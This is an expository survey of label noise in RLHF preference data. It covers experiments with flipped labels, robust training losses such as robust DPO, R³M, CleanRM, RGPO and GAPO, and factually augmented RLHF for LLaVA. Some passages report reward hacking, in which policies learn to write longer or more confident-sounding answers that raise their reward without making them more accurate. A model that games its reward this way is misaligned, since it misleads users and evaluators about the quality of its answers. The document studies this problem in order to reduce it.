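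This arithmetic doesn't show how much worse a real model gets, but Gao and colleagues at Google Research measured it by adding known amounts of preference noise. They counted a label as correct if it agreed with the trusted model mentioned earlier, an 11-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They trained one gold model for each of two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and continuing conversations with an assistant.

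A much smaller language model, with 770 million parameters, wrote eight responses to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. They then labeled the pairs in three ways:

- Random noise flips the gold model's choice with a fixed probability, whatever the responses are like. It imitates slips.
- Stochastic noise draws the label from the Bradley–Terry probability after dividing the gold reward difference by a temperature. A higher temperature gives more errors, and they fall mostly on pairs with similar scores. To get 40% noise on the summaries, the researchers had to set the temperature to 3.9.
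- Gaussian noise adds a separate random error to each response's gold score and picks the response with the higher total. It imitates an imperfect reward model doing the labeling.

They tuned each method to produce noise rates from 5% to 50%, trained the small model with DPO on the resulting labels, and repeated each experiment five to ten times with different random seeds. The gold model then scored responses from the trained model and from the same model before DPO. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which the trained model's response scored higher.

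Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even at 45% noise, the trained model beat its starting point more than half the time, but at 50% it lost more often than it won, so training on pure noise made the model worse. The curve looks much as the theory suggests. The factor $1-2\varepsilon$ falls from 1 to 0.4 over the first 30 points of noise, and a dataset of this size is apparently large enough to make up for that. Going from 40% to 45% noise halves the factor, from 0.2 to 0.1.

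The three kinds of noise did about equal harm at equal rates, but they did not respond to the same remedy. The researchers first tried stronger regularization, which is meant to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. A larger $\beta$, which keeps the policy nearer to its starting point, generally didn't help and sometimes made the results worse. The flip formula partly explains why, since noise has already shrunk the learned gaps and a larger $\beta$ shrinks their effect further. More dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, clearly made the results worse.

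Filtering worked better. The researchers used the gold model to estimate confidence in each pair and kept only pairs above a threshold. A threshold of 0.8, for example, keeps pairs whose scores differ by at least 1.39. This discarded more than half the data but still improved the results at every noise rate for stochastic and Gaussian noise, because most of their errors occur in close pairs. It did not help with random noise, which is just as common among clear pairs as close ones. At a threshold of 0.99, so little data remained that performance fell for all three types of noise.

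A developer would find this filter hard to copy because it uses the gold model's scores, and someone who had those could simply relabel the data. The experiment covers one training method and one family of small, older models, with a single kind of noise in each run. The gold model also scored the results, so they could not reveal any bias it had inherited from people.

### Rankings hold while confidence collapses

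The results in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* seem more reassuring. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They then measured how often each model scored the rater's chosen response higher on pairs it had not seen. They concluded that performance is unaffected until 30–40% of the labels are flipped.

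With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. These percentages understate the loss, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. A model that starts at 70% accuracy and keeps 90% of it ends at 63%, so it loses about a third of its advantage over guessing. The largest drop was on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where a 7-billion-parameter model kept only 78.9%. On the GPT-4-labeled UltraFeedback, every model kept at least 93%.

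Shen and colleagues also found that flipping more labels made the reward models less confident. For all models and datasets, the predicted probability that the chosen response would win moved towards 50%. It moved faster for HH-RLHF and for a set of votes from a public chatbot comparison site than for the other two datasets, and the researchers suspect that HH-RLHF had more noise to begin with. Accuracy held up because most predictions stayed above 50%.

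Flipping labels even improved one measure, calibration error, which is the average difference between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On UltraFeedback, it fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped. The original model was overconfident, and the noise happened to lower its confidence towards its accuracy. Lower calibration error doesn't by itself make a better reward model, since a model that gave every response a 50% chance would have no calibration error and still be useless.

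In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped between 10% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF, trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and measured both accuracy and reward differences. For the smaller model, flipping 30% of the labels lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. This was about a quarter of the 17.4-point drop from flipping half the labels, which removes all information from them.

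The average reward difference fell much faster. It halved at a flip rate of 16% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. The formula gives similar figures of 19% for a pair that splits raters 90–10 and about 25% for a close pair. The models became less confident in general, but did not make confident mistakes more often. A reward model trained with half the labels flipped still tended to score longer responses higher, so its scores were not simply random.

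Wu then tested the reward models with best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. He used up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and judged the picks with a reward model trained on the unflipped labels. The benefit of selection shrank as the flip rate rose, and at 50% the picks were no better than random ones. The scores from every reward model still rose as N grew, even from the one trained on random labels, so a developer who looked only at those scores could not have told that selection had stopped helping.

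### Whether the two studies conflict

The results of Gao and colleagues and of Shen and colleagues are more similar than their conclusions suggest. Both found modest losses up to a noise rate of about 30% and serious problems at around 40%. But they measured different things, since Shen and colleagues never trained a policy. Accuracy on pairs depends only on which response got the higher score, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 3. In reinforcement learning, however, the size of the lead affects how strongly the policy changes.

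Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that if a reward model gives similar scores to all the responses a policy is likely to write, training is slow, however accurate the ranking is. To test this, they compressed a gold reward model's scores without changing their order. The compressed model ranked every pair correctly, but a 2.8-billion-parameter policy trained on it improved more slowly than policies trained on reward models whose accuracy on the policy's own responses was about two-thirds or lower. The less accurate models' advantage was partly temporary, because with enough training an inaccurate reward model stops helping and can start to make the policy worse.

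Shrinking the gaps can't fully explain how noise harms training. Developers often rescale rewards before training, as Razin and colleagues did to make their comparison fair, and rescaling undoes any shrinkage that affects all gaps equally. It can't undo the extra shrinkage of large gaps, or the errors in individual scores that come from having too little data for the noise rate.

Wu's selection experiment is evidence of those mistakes. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so shrinking the gaps without changing the order would not have reduced its benefit. The benefit did shrink, so the reward models must have become worse at ranking the responses. A modest drop in pairwise accuracy can greatly reduce the benefit, because the reward model has to find the best of 64 responses, and a single bad response with an inflated score can be chosen instead.

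### What simulated noise leaves out

Aouad and colleagues tested their scaling law on the 300,000 noisy Bradley–Terry labels, 33.6% of which contradicted their gold model's ranking. The best achievable improvement still grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The formula explained about 95–96% of the variation, compared with about 99% for the same models without noise. The researchers suggest that the noise takes additional comparisons to average out.

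This is good evidence that more data keeps helping when labels are noisy, but weaker evidence that noise does little harm. Each curve was fitted with its own height and slope, so a curve could fit well and still lie lower. The researchers also used best-of-N and a closely related reweighting of existing responses instead of training a policy.

The noise was also mild, because the labels were drawn from the Bradley–Terry model that the reward model's loss assumes. The better response was always more likely to win, and most of the wrong labels were on pairs where it was only slightly better. With unlimited data, such labels would not distort the reward. If the same 33.6% of labels had been flipped at random, regardless of how close the pair was, no learned reward difference could have exceeded 0.68.

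Most other experiments flip labels at random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls swapping a fixed share of pairs the standard protocol, and says it represents noisy, subjective or contradictory human labels. But people make more errors on some pairs than on others, and their errors are often biased in the same direction. Random flips also don't distinguish differences of taste from mistakes. If 30% of raters prefer the shorter of two answers, the labels look the same as if every rater preferred the longer one and 30% of the labels were flipped. A reward model learns the same thing in both cases, although only the second contains mistakes.

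Wu's results suggest that the harm depends on which labels are wrong. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward differences made his reward models nearly useless, while flipping the 30% with the largest differences did much less damage. He argues that reward models learn the most from close pairs, where he also expects people's choices to be least stable. The result is surprising, since reversing the clearest preferences would seem more harmful, and it rests on one dataset and two small models.

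Experiments that start from human labels also understate the total noise. Wu estimates that 10–15% of the labels in HH-RLHF were already wrong before he changed any. If 15% are wrong and an experimenter flips 30% at random, 36% end up wrong, rather than 45%, because some flips correct existing errors. Experiments that start from a gold reward model avoid this problem, but they leave out any mistakes that people and the gold model share.

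Researchers who train models with automatic answer checkers, for example in mathematics, have a similar disagreement. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) shows that flipping every reward in a group of answers exactly reverses the training update, so if this happens less than half the time, the average update still points the right way. But *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) finds measurable losses at noise rates of 20–30% and no safe level of noise.

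*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such checkers and finds that most of these conflicts disappear when errors are separated by type. Of the two studies above, the first flipped rewards at random, while the second used the model's own wrong answers as the answer key. In general, random errors mostly slow learning, but errors that a policy can learn to trigger can stop it from improving or ruin it, sometimes even if they are rare at first. Although these findings are about checkers rather than human raters, raters' weakness for a confident tone looks like the second kind of error, because a policy can easily learn to sound confident.

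Large errors in real preference data can also go unnoticed. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, one of the most widely used datasets. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

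## Training on labels known to contain errors

Nobody can check every label in a large dataset by hand, so many researchers have changed the training method instead. They keep the binary preference labels, including the wrong ones, and adjust the size or direction of each label's effect on the model.

### Label smoothing

The simplest change is label smoothing, which treats each label as probably right instead of certainly right. Let $\mathcal{L}(w,l)$ be the ordinary loss for a pair in which $w$ is the recorded winner, and $\mathcal{L}(l,w)$ the same loss with the two responses swapped. The smoothed loss mixes them:

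$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l)+\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)$$

The ordinary loss on a pair always falls as the model scores the recorded winner further above the loser, so a model that memorizes its training data becomes very confident about every label, right or wrong. Smoothing limits this confidence. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the loss is lowest when the model gives the recorded winner a 90% chance, which is a reward difference of 2.20, and any larger difference raises the loss.

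Label smoothing limits overconfidence, but it doesn't undo the effect of flipped labels. In the earlier example, 90% of raters prefer the first response and a fifth of the labels flip, so 74% of labels favor it. Smoothing with $\varepsilon=0.2$ has the same effect as flipping a fifth of the labels again. The best-fitting probability that the first response is preferred drops to $0.8\times0.74+0.2\times0.26$, or 64.4%, and the learned reward difference falls from 1.05 to 0.59, even further from the true difference of 2.20.

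### Subtracting the expected errors

*Provably Robust DPO* replaces the plus sign with a minus sign and rescales the result:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

To see why this works, let $w$ be the response that should have won. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the label is right and the formula applies as written. With probability $\varepsilon$ the label has flipped, and $w$ and $l$ change places. The average is

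$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)\mathcal{L}(w,l)-\varepsilon\mathcal{L}(l,w)\big]+\varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)\mathcal{L}(l,w)-\varepsilon\mathcal{L}(w,l)\big]}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The two terms in $\mathcal{L}(l,w)$ cancel, leaving $(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2$ times $\mathcal{L}(w,l)$. Since $(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2$ equals $1-2\varepsilon$, the average is exactly the loss on clean labels.

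Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the model is 90% confident in the right response. The ordinary loss is 0.105 if the label is right and 2.303 if it has flipped. The robust loss is $(0.8\times0.105-0.2\times2.303)/0.6$, or −0.63, on a right label, and 3.04 on a flipped one. With four right labels for every flipped one, the robust loss averages 0.105, the same as the ordinary loss when no labels have flipped. In the 74% example, the robust loss recovers the original 90% and the full reward difference of 2.20.

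The correction works only on average, and it makes the update from a single wrong label larger. The size of an update depends on a weight, which in ordinary DPO is the probability the model gives to the rejected response. The robust loss adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to this weight, while smoothing subtracts $\varepsilon$. In the example, the robust loss raises the weight of a right label from 0.10 to 0.43 and the weight of a flipped label from 0.90 to 1.23. Training still reaches the right result because right labels outnumber wrong ones among similar pairs.

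The weight also never drops below 0.33 here, however confident the model is. With one label per pair, a model that can memorize the labels can keep lowering the robust loss by widening every gap. The paper's guarantee avoids this by assuming that the model's parameters stay within fixed bounds, but a developer has to stop training in time.

The researchers tested the method on film reviews. GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, continued the opening words of a review, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive the result was. They built 10,000 training pairs from these scores, leaving out pairs with similar scores, and flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO reached an average score of 0.88. Smoothing lowered this to 0.83, while robust DPO raised it to 0.99, matching DPO on clean labels. With a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, the score was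 0.78 without any correction, and smoothing raised it to 0.87 and the robust loss to 0.94.

This is close to an ideal case for robust DPO, because the errors were exactly the kind it assumes. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF, whose error rate is unknown, the gains were smaller. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and GPT-4 as judge, DPO improved the win rate against the dataset's chosen responses by 45.8% over the starting model, and robust DPO improved it by 51.2%.

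### When the assumed error rate is wrong

For HH-RLHF, the researchers tried values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.4 and kept 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs. Those pairs come from the same raters, so their labels contain errors too. A wrong guess for $\varepsilon$ can distort the fitted preference. In the 74% example, the robust loss with a guess of $\hat\varepsilon$ fits a preference of $(0.74-\hat\varepsilon)/(1-2\hat\varepsilon)$.

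| Assumed flip rate (the true rate is 20%) | Preference that training aims for | Learned reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 25% | 98% | 3.89 |
| 30% | 110% | no limit |

Underestimating the rate of label errors leaves some of their damage in place, which is fairly harmless. Overestimating it is worse, because the correction can imply an impossible preference, such as 110%. The loss then has no minimum, and training pushes the two responses' scores apart for as long as it runs. This happens first with pairs on which people nearly all agree.

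Even a correct guess of the flip rate helps less as the true rate approaches one half. At 45%, the same 90%-confident model has a robust loss of −9.78 on a right label and 12.19 on a flipped one. The average is still 0.105, but the method needs many more labels to estimate it because large positive and negative losses nearly cancel.

The formula also assumes that every pair has the same flip rate. On pairs where a confident false answer fools 60% of raters, setting the flip rate $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 strengthens the bias toward that answer. The loss corrects for random flips that would have reduced a 67% majority to 60%, so the false answer's reward lead grows from 0.41 to 0.69.

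### Treating bad labels as rare exceptions

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, drop the single error rate. Their method, R³M, gives every pair $i$ its own correction term $\delta_i$ inside the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{recorded choice}_i)=\sigma(\Delta_i+\delta_i)$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. A large $\delta_i$ can explain a label without any change in the rewards. If this were free, the model could explain every label that way and learn nothing, so the loss charges $\lambda|\delta_i|$ for it. This kind of penalty sets most of the terms to exactly zero, as it does in the lasso. Training alternates between two steps. It first finds the best $\delta_i$ for the current rewards, which has a simple formula, and then updates the reward model with that $\delta_i$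 held fixed:

$$\delta_i=\max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}-\Delta_i,\;0\right\}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.3, the logarithm is 0.85. Suppose the reward model scores "1869" above the paragraph with the wrong date by 2.20, and the rater chose the paragraph. Then $\delta_i$ is 3.04, and the label's update weight falls from 0.90 to 0.30. If the rater had chosen "1869", $\delta_i$ would be zero and the weight would stay at 0.10. R³M caps every label's weight at $\lambda$, so it reduces the influence of the labels that most contradict the model, whereas Robust DPO would raise the wrong label's weight. But which labels the cap affects depends on what the model has learned so far. If the model has already come to favor confident paragraphs, R³M reduces the weight of labels from raters who knew the date.

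Bukharin and colleagues prove that the learned reward can be as accurate as one learned from clean labels if few labels are corrupted. Their error bound contains the term $s/n$, where $s$ is the number of corrupted labels and $n$ is the number of pairs. If 10% of labels are corrupted, this term stays at 0.1 however much data the developer collects. The guarantee therefore suits data with a few careless or malicious raters better than data with a steady rate of ordinary mistakes.

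R³M was tested on three simulated robots, using artificial preferences with three kinds of error. One kind fell mostly on close pairs, another came from judging a movement mainly by its end, and the third reversed the clearest pairs in each batch. Each robot's score was its performance as a share of what it achieved when trained on the true reward. R³M outperformed the ordinary loss in every combination except one, in which only 6.25% of the labels were wrong.

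R³M often improved scores substantially when the errors fell on close pairs, in one case raising a four-legged robot's score from 0.67 to 0.85. But when a quarter of the labels were wrong and the errors fell on the clearest pairs, the three robots scored only 0.08 to 0.21 with the ordinary loss and 0.16 to 0.26 with R³M. The robot result may not hold elsewhere, because Wu had found that errors on clear pairs did comparatively little harm to his language reward models.

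In the language experiments, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on unmodified human labels. Claude 3 Sonnet compared its responses with those of the model before DPO. Adding R³M raised DPO's win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% on HH-RLHF dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. A simpler method trains once, discards pairs with a low learned reward difference, and trains again. It reached 62.6% on summaries with twice the computation, but only 55.1% on dialogue, which is lower than DPO alone.

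### Finding suspect pairs with an ensemble

A developer can also look for bad labels directly and then decide what to do with them. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different random order. For every pair, they averaged the ten score differences between the chosen and rejected responses and called this average the preference strength. A high value means that the models consistently score the chosen response higher. A value near zero means that the two responses get similar scores on average, and a negative value means that the rejected response gets a higher average score, even though the models trained on that label.

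About 25% of the training pairs had a negative strength. In one, with a strength of −5.86, the user asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the rater picked "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of study tips. A pair in which both responses asked what kind of running program the user wanted had a strength of 0.003. The strength was 9.16 for a pair in which the rater picked a refusal to give a singer's home address over a response that supplied one.

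To check the measure, the researchers had GPT-4 label a separate validation set, then sorted the pairs by strength and divided them into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the strongest pairs, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the weakest, where the ten models disagreed most with the human label.

They then split the training data into tenths by strength and trained a new reward model on each tenth. The models trained on the weakest 20% of pairs did worse than random guessing on the validation set. Those trained on the next 20% were right about half the time, and the remaining pairs were useful for training. The strongest tenth didn't produce the best model, apparently because its pairs were so easy that the model learned superficial patterns and the training loss quickly fell to zero.

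A model that does worse than guessing has learned preferences in reverse. When the researchers flipped the labels of the weakest pairs and trained again, validation accuracy improved markedly. Label smoothing is a milder treatment that reduces confidence in a suspect label without reversing it. It also helped with the strongest tenth of pairs, where it kept the loss from reaching zero.

Part of this result follows from how the pairs were chosen, so it doesn't show that the labels in the weakest fifth of HH-RLHF are wrong. The ensemble learned the majority pattern in the data, and the weakest pairs are the ones that go against it. Training on these pairs alone would teach the opposite pattern whether their labels came from mistakes, from a minority with different tastes, or from the few raters who checked the facts.

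The results also depended on the choice of test labels. On the original validation labels, the reward models trained without flipping or smoothing scored highest, peaking at around 4,500 steps. On GPT-4's labels, and on the pairs where GPT-4 and the raters agreed, these models fluctuated in accuracy, while the models trained on flipped or smoothed labels were steadier and did better overall. Wang and colleagues interpret the first result as overfitting to noise, which is plausible but assumes that GPT-4's labels are more accurate than the original ones.

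The effect on the policy is perhaps more persuasive. The researchers ran reinforcement learning without the KL penalty, so only the reward model guided the policy. The policy's distance from its starting point grew steadily with the corrected reward models, but rose sharply late in training and fluctuated widely with the uncorrected one. GPT-4 Turbo judged the policies trained with the corrected reward models clearly better at handling harmful requests, with a smaller improvement on ordinary requests for help.

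These methods imply very different amounts of noise in the same dataset. In HH-RLHF, R³M treated 1.2% of pairs as outliers, robust DPO worked best with an assumed error rate of 10% (the lowest value tried), and the ensemble contradicted about 25% of labels. The classifier in the optimal-transport paper flagged 39.0% of its samples. Researchers chose the settings behind the first two numbers because they gave good results, so those numbers don't measure how often raters were wrong.

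### Using a few clean labels

More recent methods try to estimate how likely each label is to be wrong. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this, assuming that the developer has a small set of expert-checked labels and a large set of noisy ones. It uses ratings of single responses, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, rather than comparisons between pairs of responses.

Each response $x$ has two error rates. $\mu(x)$ is the chance that raters mark it bad when it is good, and $\nu(x)$ is the chance that they mark it good when it is bad. A small neural network guesses both rates from the prompt and response. CleanRM then corrects the observed rating $r$, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad:

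$$\hat r=\frac{r-\nu(x)}{1-\mu(x)-\nu(x)}$$

If $\mu$ is 0.1 and $\nu$ is 0.3, a "good" rating becomes 1.17 and a "bad" rating becomes −0.5. These values average out to the correct rating. Raters mark a good response "good" 90% of the time, so its corrected ratings average 1. They mark a bad response "good" 30% of the time, so its corrected ratings average 0.

CleanRM uses the clean labels to check the network's estimates of the error rates. If the estimates are right, the corrected ratings should look like the clean ones for similar responses. CleanRM measures the mismatch by optimal transport, which matches the items in one set with those in another so that the total penalty is as small as possible. A match has a higher penalty if the two responses differ in meaning or if their ratings differ. Training adjusts the network's estimates to lower the total penalty. CleanRM then trains the reward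 model with a corrected loss, which becomes the robust DPO formula if the two error rates are equal and the same for every response.

Pan and colleagues turned the scores in three datasets into good or bad ratings. They set aside 5% as clean and added errors to the rest, at rates that varied by response. They then compared CleanRM with 20 other methods for noisy labels. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the clean test ratings that the reward model explains. A negative value means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

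| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM's loss with one error rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| SelectiveRM, the group's earlier method without clean labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef, the best rival with clean labels | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Estimating a separate rate for each response accounts for much of the gain, as one would expect when errors vary by response. The clean labels add less than one might expect. SelectiveRM comes fairly close to CleanRM without them, and several rivals that had clean labels did worse than SelectiveRM. CleanRM was not the best by every measure, since on each dataset some rivals had a lower average absolute error.

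The better reward models led to safer policies. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.665 for safety on HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, after reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the noisy PKU-SafeRLHF labels. It scored 0.794 with CleanRM and 0.749 with TrainRef.

"Clean" in these experiments means the dataset's original ratings. If the original raters shared a bias, the 5%, the rest of the training data and the test set all contain it, so no method would score lower for learning it. Labels from experts who check facts would be a better standard, and could in principle correct shared errors too. The experiments don't test that, and the extension to preference pairs remains future work.

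### Estimating how reliable each rater is

When several people label the same pair, their pattern of agreement gives some information about how reliable each of them is. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called RGPO that uses this information. RGPO adapts a technique that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for estimating the error rates of individual observers.

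RGPO assumes that each pair has a true preference (A, B or tie) and describes each rater with a table of nine probabilities, which are the chances of the rater answering A, B or tie for each possible true preference. Both the true preferences and the tables are unknown, so RGPO estimates them in turn. It uses the current tables to calculate how likely each true preference is for every pair, uses those probabilities to update the tables, and repeats until the estimates settle.

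Suppose two raters who are each right 60% of the time choose answer A, and one who is right 90% of the time chooses answer B. If we ignore ties and assume A and B were equally likely to be better before the votes, the two votes for A multiply its odds by $(0.6/0.4)^2$, or 2.25, and the vote for B multiplies its odds by $0.9/0.1$, or 9. B is therefore the better answer with 80% probability, even though most of the raters chose A.

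RGPO then drops the pairs that are most likely true ties and weights the rest by how much reliable raters agree. The weighting is mild. With the formula's scaling setting at 1, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, and a three-to-two split among equally reliable raters gets 0.51.

Huang and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, which 227 raters labeled, and on HelpSteer2 with its contested pairs included. They trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters using DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO, and scored them on two benchmarks that use a language model as judge. Adding RGPO raised 32 of the 36 scores and slightly lowered the other four. For DPO on MultiPref with the Llama 3 model, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers, rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder requests, the win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%.

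Most of the improvement came from re-estimating the labels. With that step alone, the two scores were 37.5% and 45.4%, compared with 35.8% and 42.5% with the weights alone. Re-estimating the labels also raised the share of ties in MultiPref from 12% to 29%, so RGPO discards many more contested pairs than a simple vote does. Removing the pairs that raters felt least sure about gave a smaller gain, which suggests that the choice of which pairs to remove matters.

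HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each annotation's position in the record as one of six raters. They found differences between the positions, and the scores mostly improved, but the reliability estimates are hard to interpret because many people may have filled the same position.

A more basic problem is that RGPO judges a rater's reliability by agreement with the other raters. Zhang and colleagues found that most disagreements in these same two datasets come from taste and unclear prompts, so a rater with unusual tastes will look unreliable. So will a rater who looks up dates when the others don't. Huang and colleagues say that the true preference in their model is a statistical summary, not meant to force one correct answer, but training still treats it as the correct label. The votes alone can't show that most raters are right, because a version with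 A and B swapped in every inferred truth, and the tables changed to match, fits the votes equally well.

### Giving less weight to unstable pairs

*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) introduces GAPO, a method that gives less weight to pairs on which the model's preference is unstable. It uses neither clean labels nor repeated ones. For each batch, GAPO finds the small change in the model's parameters that would most reduce the average margin, where a pair's margin is the chosen response's log-probability per token minus the rejected response's. It makes this change temporarily, measures how much each pair's margin falls, and restores the model. The real update then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins fell most. The extra calculation roughly doubles the time per step.

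An unstable pair, under this definition, may still have a correct label, so the researchers tested whether GAPO gives mislabeled pairs less weight. They flipped 20% of labels at random and followed 2,000 pairs through training. After one pass through the data, flipped pairs had 16.9% less weight on average than correct ones. Among the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, 30.1% had flipped labels, compared with 16.9% among the fifth with the highest. GAPO therefore tends to give mislabeled pairs less weight, but about 70% of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth have correct labels.

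Their most informative test uses systematic label errors. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, first with randomly flipped labels and then with labels flipped to favor shorter responses. They compared GAPO with ordinary DPO and with Dr. DPO, a variant designed for noisy labels. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which the trained model favored the chosen response.

| Labels flipped | DPO, random | Dr. DPO, random | GAPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, by length | GAPO, by length |
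|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

With random flips, Dr. DPO beats DPO at every rate. With length-based flips, it does worse than both DPO and guessing once 20% of the labels are wrong. Testing only on random errors would not have revealed this. GAPO does better than Dr. DPO on length-based flips, but at 40% it does no better than DPO. For all three methods, flipping 20% of labels by length lowers scores more than flipping 20% at random. DPO scored lower with 10% of labels flipped by length than with 20% or 30%, which suggests that individual runs vary by a few points, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

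GAPO's advantage may also have little to do with noise, since it already leads DPO by 3.5 points when no labels are flipped. In another test, Cho and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback. With the original labels, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 35.7% with GAPO and 32.1% with SimPO. With 20% of labels flipped at random, the rates fell to 27.8% and 25.1%, about the same drop for both methods.

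### What binary labels cannot reveal

Suppose that on pairs like the Suez one, 60% of labels favor the confident paragraph over the short correct answer. A developer can't tell from these labels alone whether 60% of people prefer the paragraph and nobody made a mistake, or whether everyone would choose the short answer if they knew the date, but 60% don't know it and are misled by the paragraph.

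Both explanations give the recorded labels the same probability, so no loss function can distinguish them from the labels alone. More labels would measure the 60% more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is correct. Pan and colleagues make a similar point about individual error rates, which they say generally can't be identified from noisy feedback alone, so they ask for a clean set.

A method that uses only labels can't tell a shared bias from a shared preference, so it has to make an assumption, usually that most labels are right. That is reasonable for accidental errors but not for a shared bias. Correcting every majority that favors longer answers would be just as wrong, because many people do want more detail. Somebody has to supply information that the vote doesn't contain, such as the year the canal opened or a mark on the sentence that gives the wrong year.

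## Giving the reward model facts about the image

Researchers can give the reward model information that the labels lack. In the best-known example, *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) applied RLHF to LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures. LLaVA often described things that weren't in the picture. When a user asked whether the jam on a slice of toast was strawberry, it answered yes, although the toast had no jam.

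Part of the problem was LLaVA's training data. GPT-4 had written the example conversations from captions and object positions, without access to the pictures, and some of the conversations didn't match the pictures. Sun and colleagues improved LLaVA by retraining it on a mixture that included about 122,000 examples based on human annotations, then used the retrained model as the starting point for RLHF.

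Ordinary RLHF did not fix the hallucinations. The researchers had built the reward model from a fine-tuned LLaVA, so it shared the policy's trouble connecting words to images and sometimes failed to detect invented details. The policy learned to write longer answers, which raised its reward without making them more accurate. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) describes a related weakness in multimodal reward models. They learn text-only shortcuts that work on pairs similar to the training data but fail on new kinds of data.

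Developers can counter reward hacking by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes, but this is expensive. Sun and colleagues instead gave their reward model existing human-written text about the images. They called the method Factually Augmented RLHF (Fact-RLHF) and the resulting model LLaVA-RLHF.

### What the raters compared

The comparisons came from 10,000 conversations that the researchers had kept out of the earlier training. The fine-tuned model wrote alternative versions of the last response in each conversation, and crowdworkers compared two of them with the image in view. The comparisons cost about $3,000, or 30 cents each.

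Raters first chose which response had fewer hallucinations, given the image. If they called it a tie, they then chose which response was more helpful or less incorrect. A fuller answer could therefore win on helpfulness only if raters judged the two responses tied on hallucinations. However, the researchers trained a single reward model on one label per pair, and the label doesn't show which criterion decided it.

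One of the worked examples in the instructions has the wrong label. According to its explanation, the first response misdescribes the position of a cat's paws and the second is accurate, but the label marks the first as having fewer hallucinations. If raters made similar mistakes, captions would not have corrected their labels.

### How a caption changes the score

In an invented example, a photograph shows a parked motorcycle, and a user asks what the rider is wearing. One response points out that nobody is on the motorcycle. The other describes a black helmet and a leather jacket and praises the rider's attention to safety. The rater looks at the picture and picks the first response.

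An ordinary reward model receives the image, the question and a response. If it can't detect from the image whether anyone is on the motorcycle, its score depends on the response's wording. Suppose it scores the helmet response 1 point higher because detailed answers won most of the other comparisons in its training data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it assigns the rater's choice a probability of only 27%.

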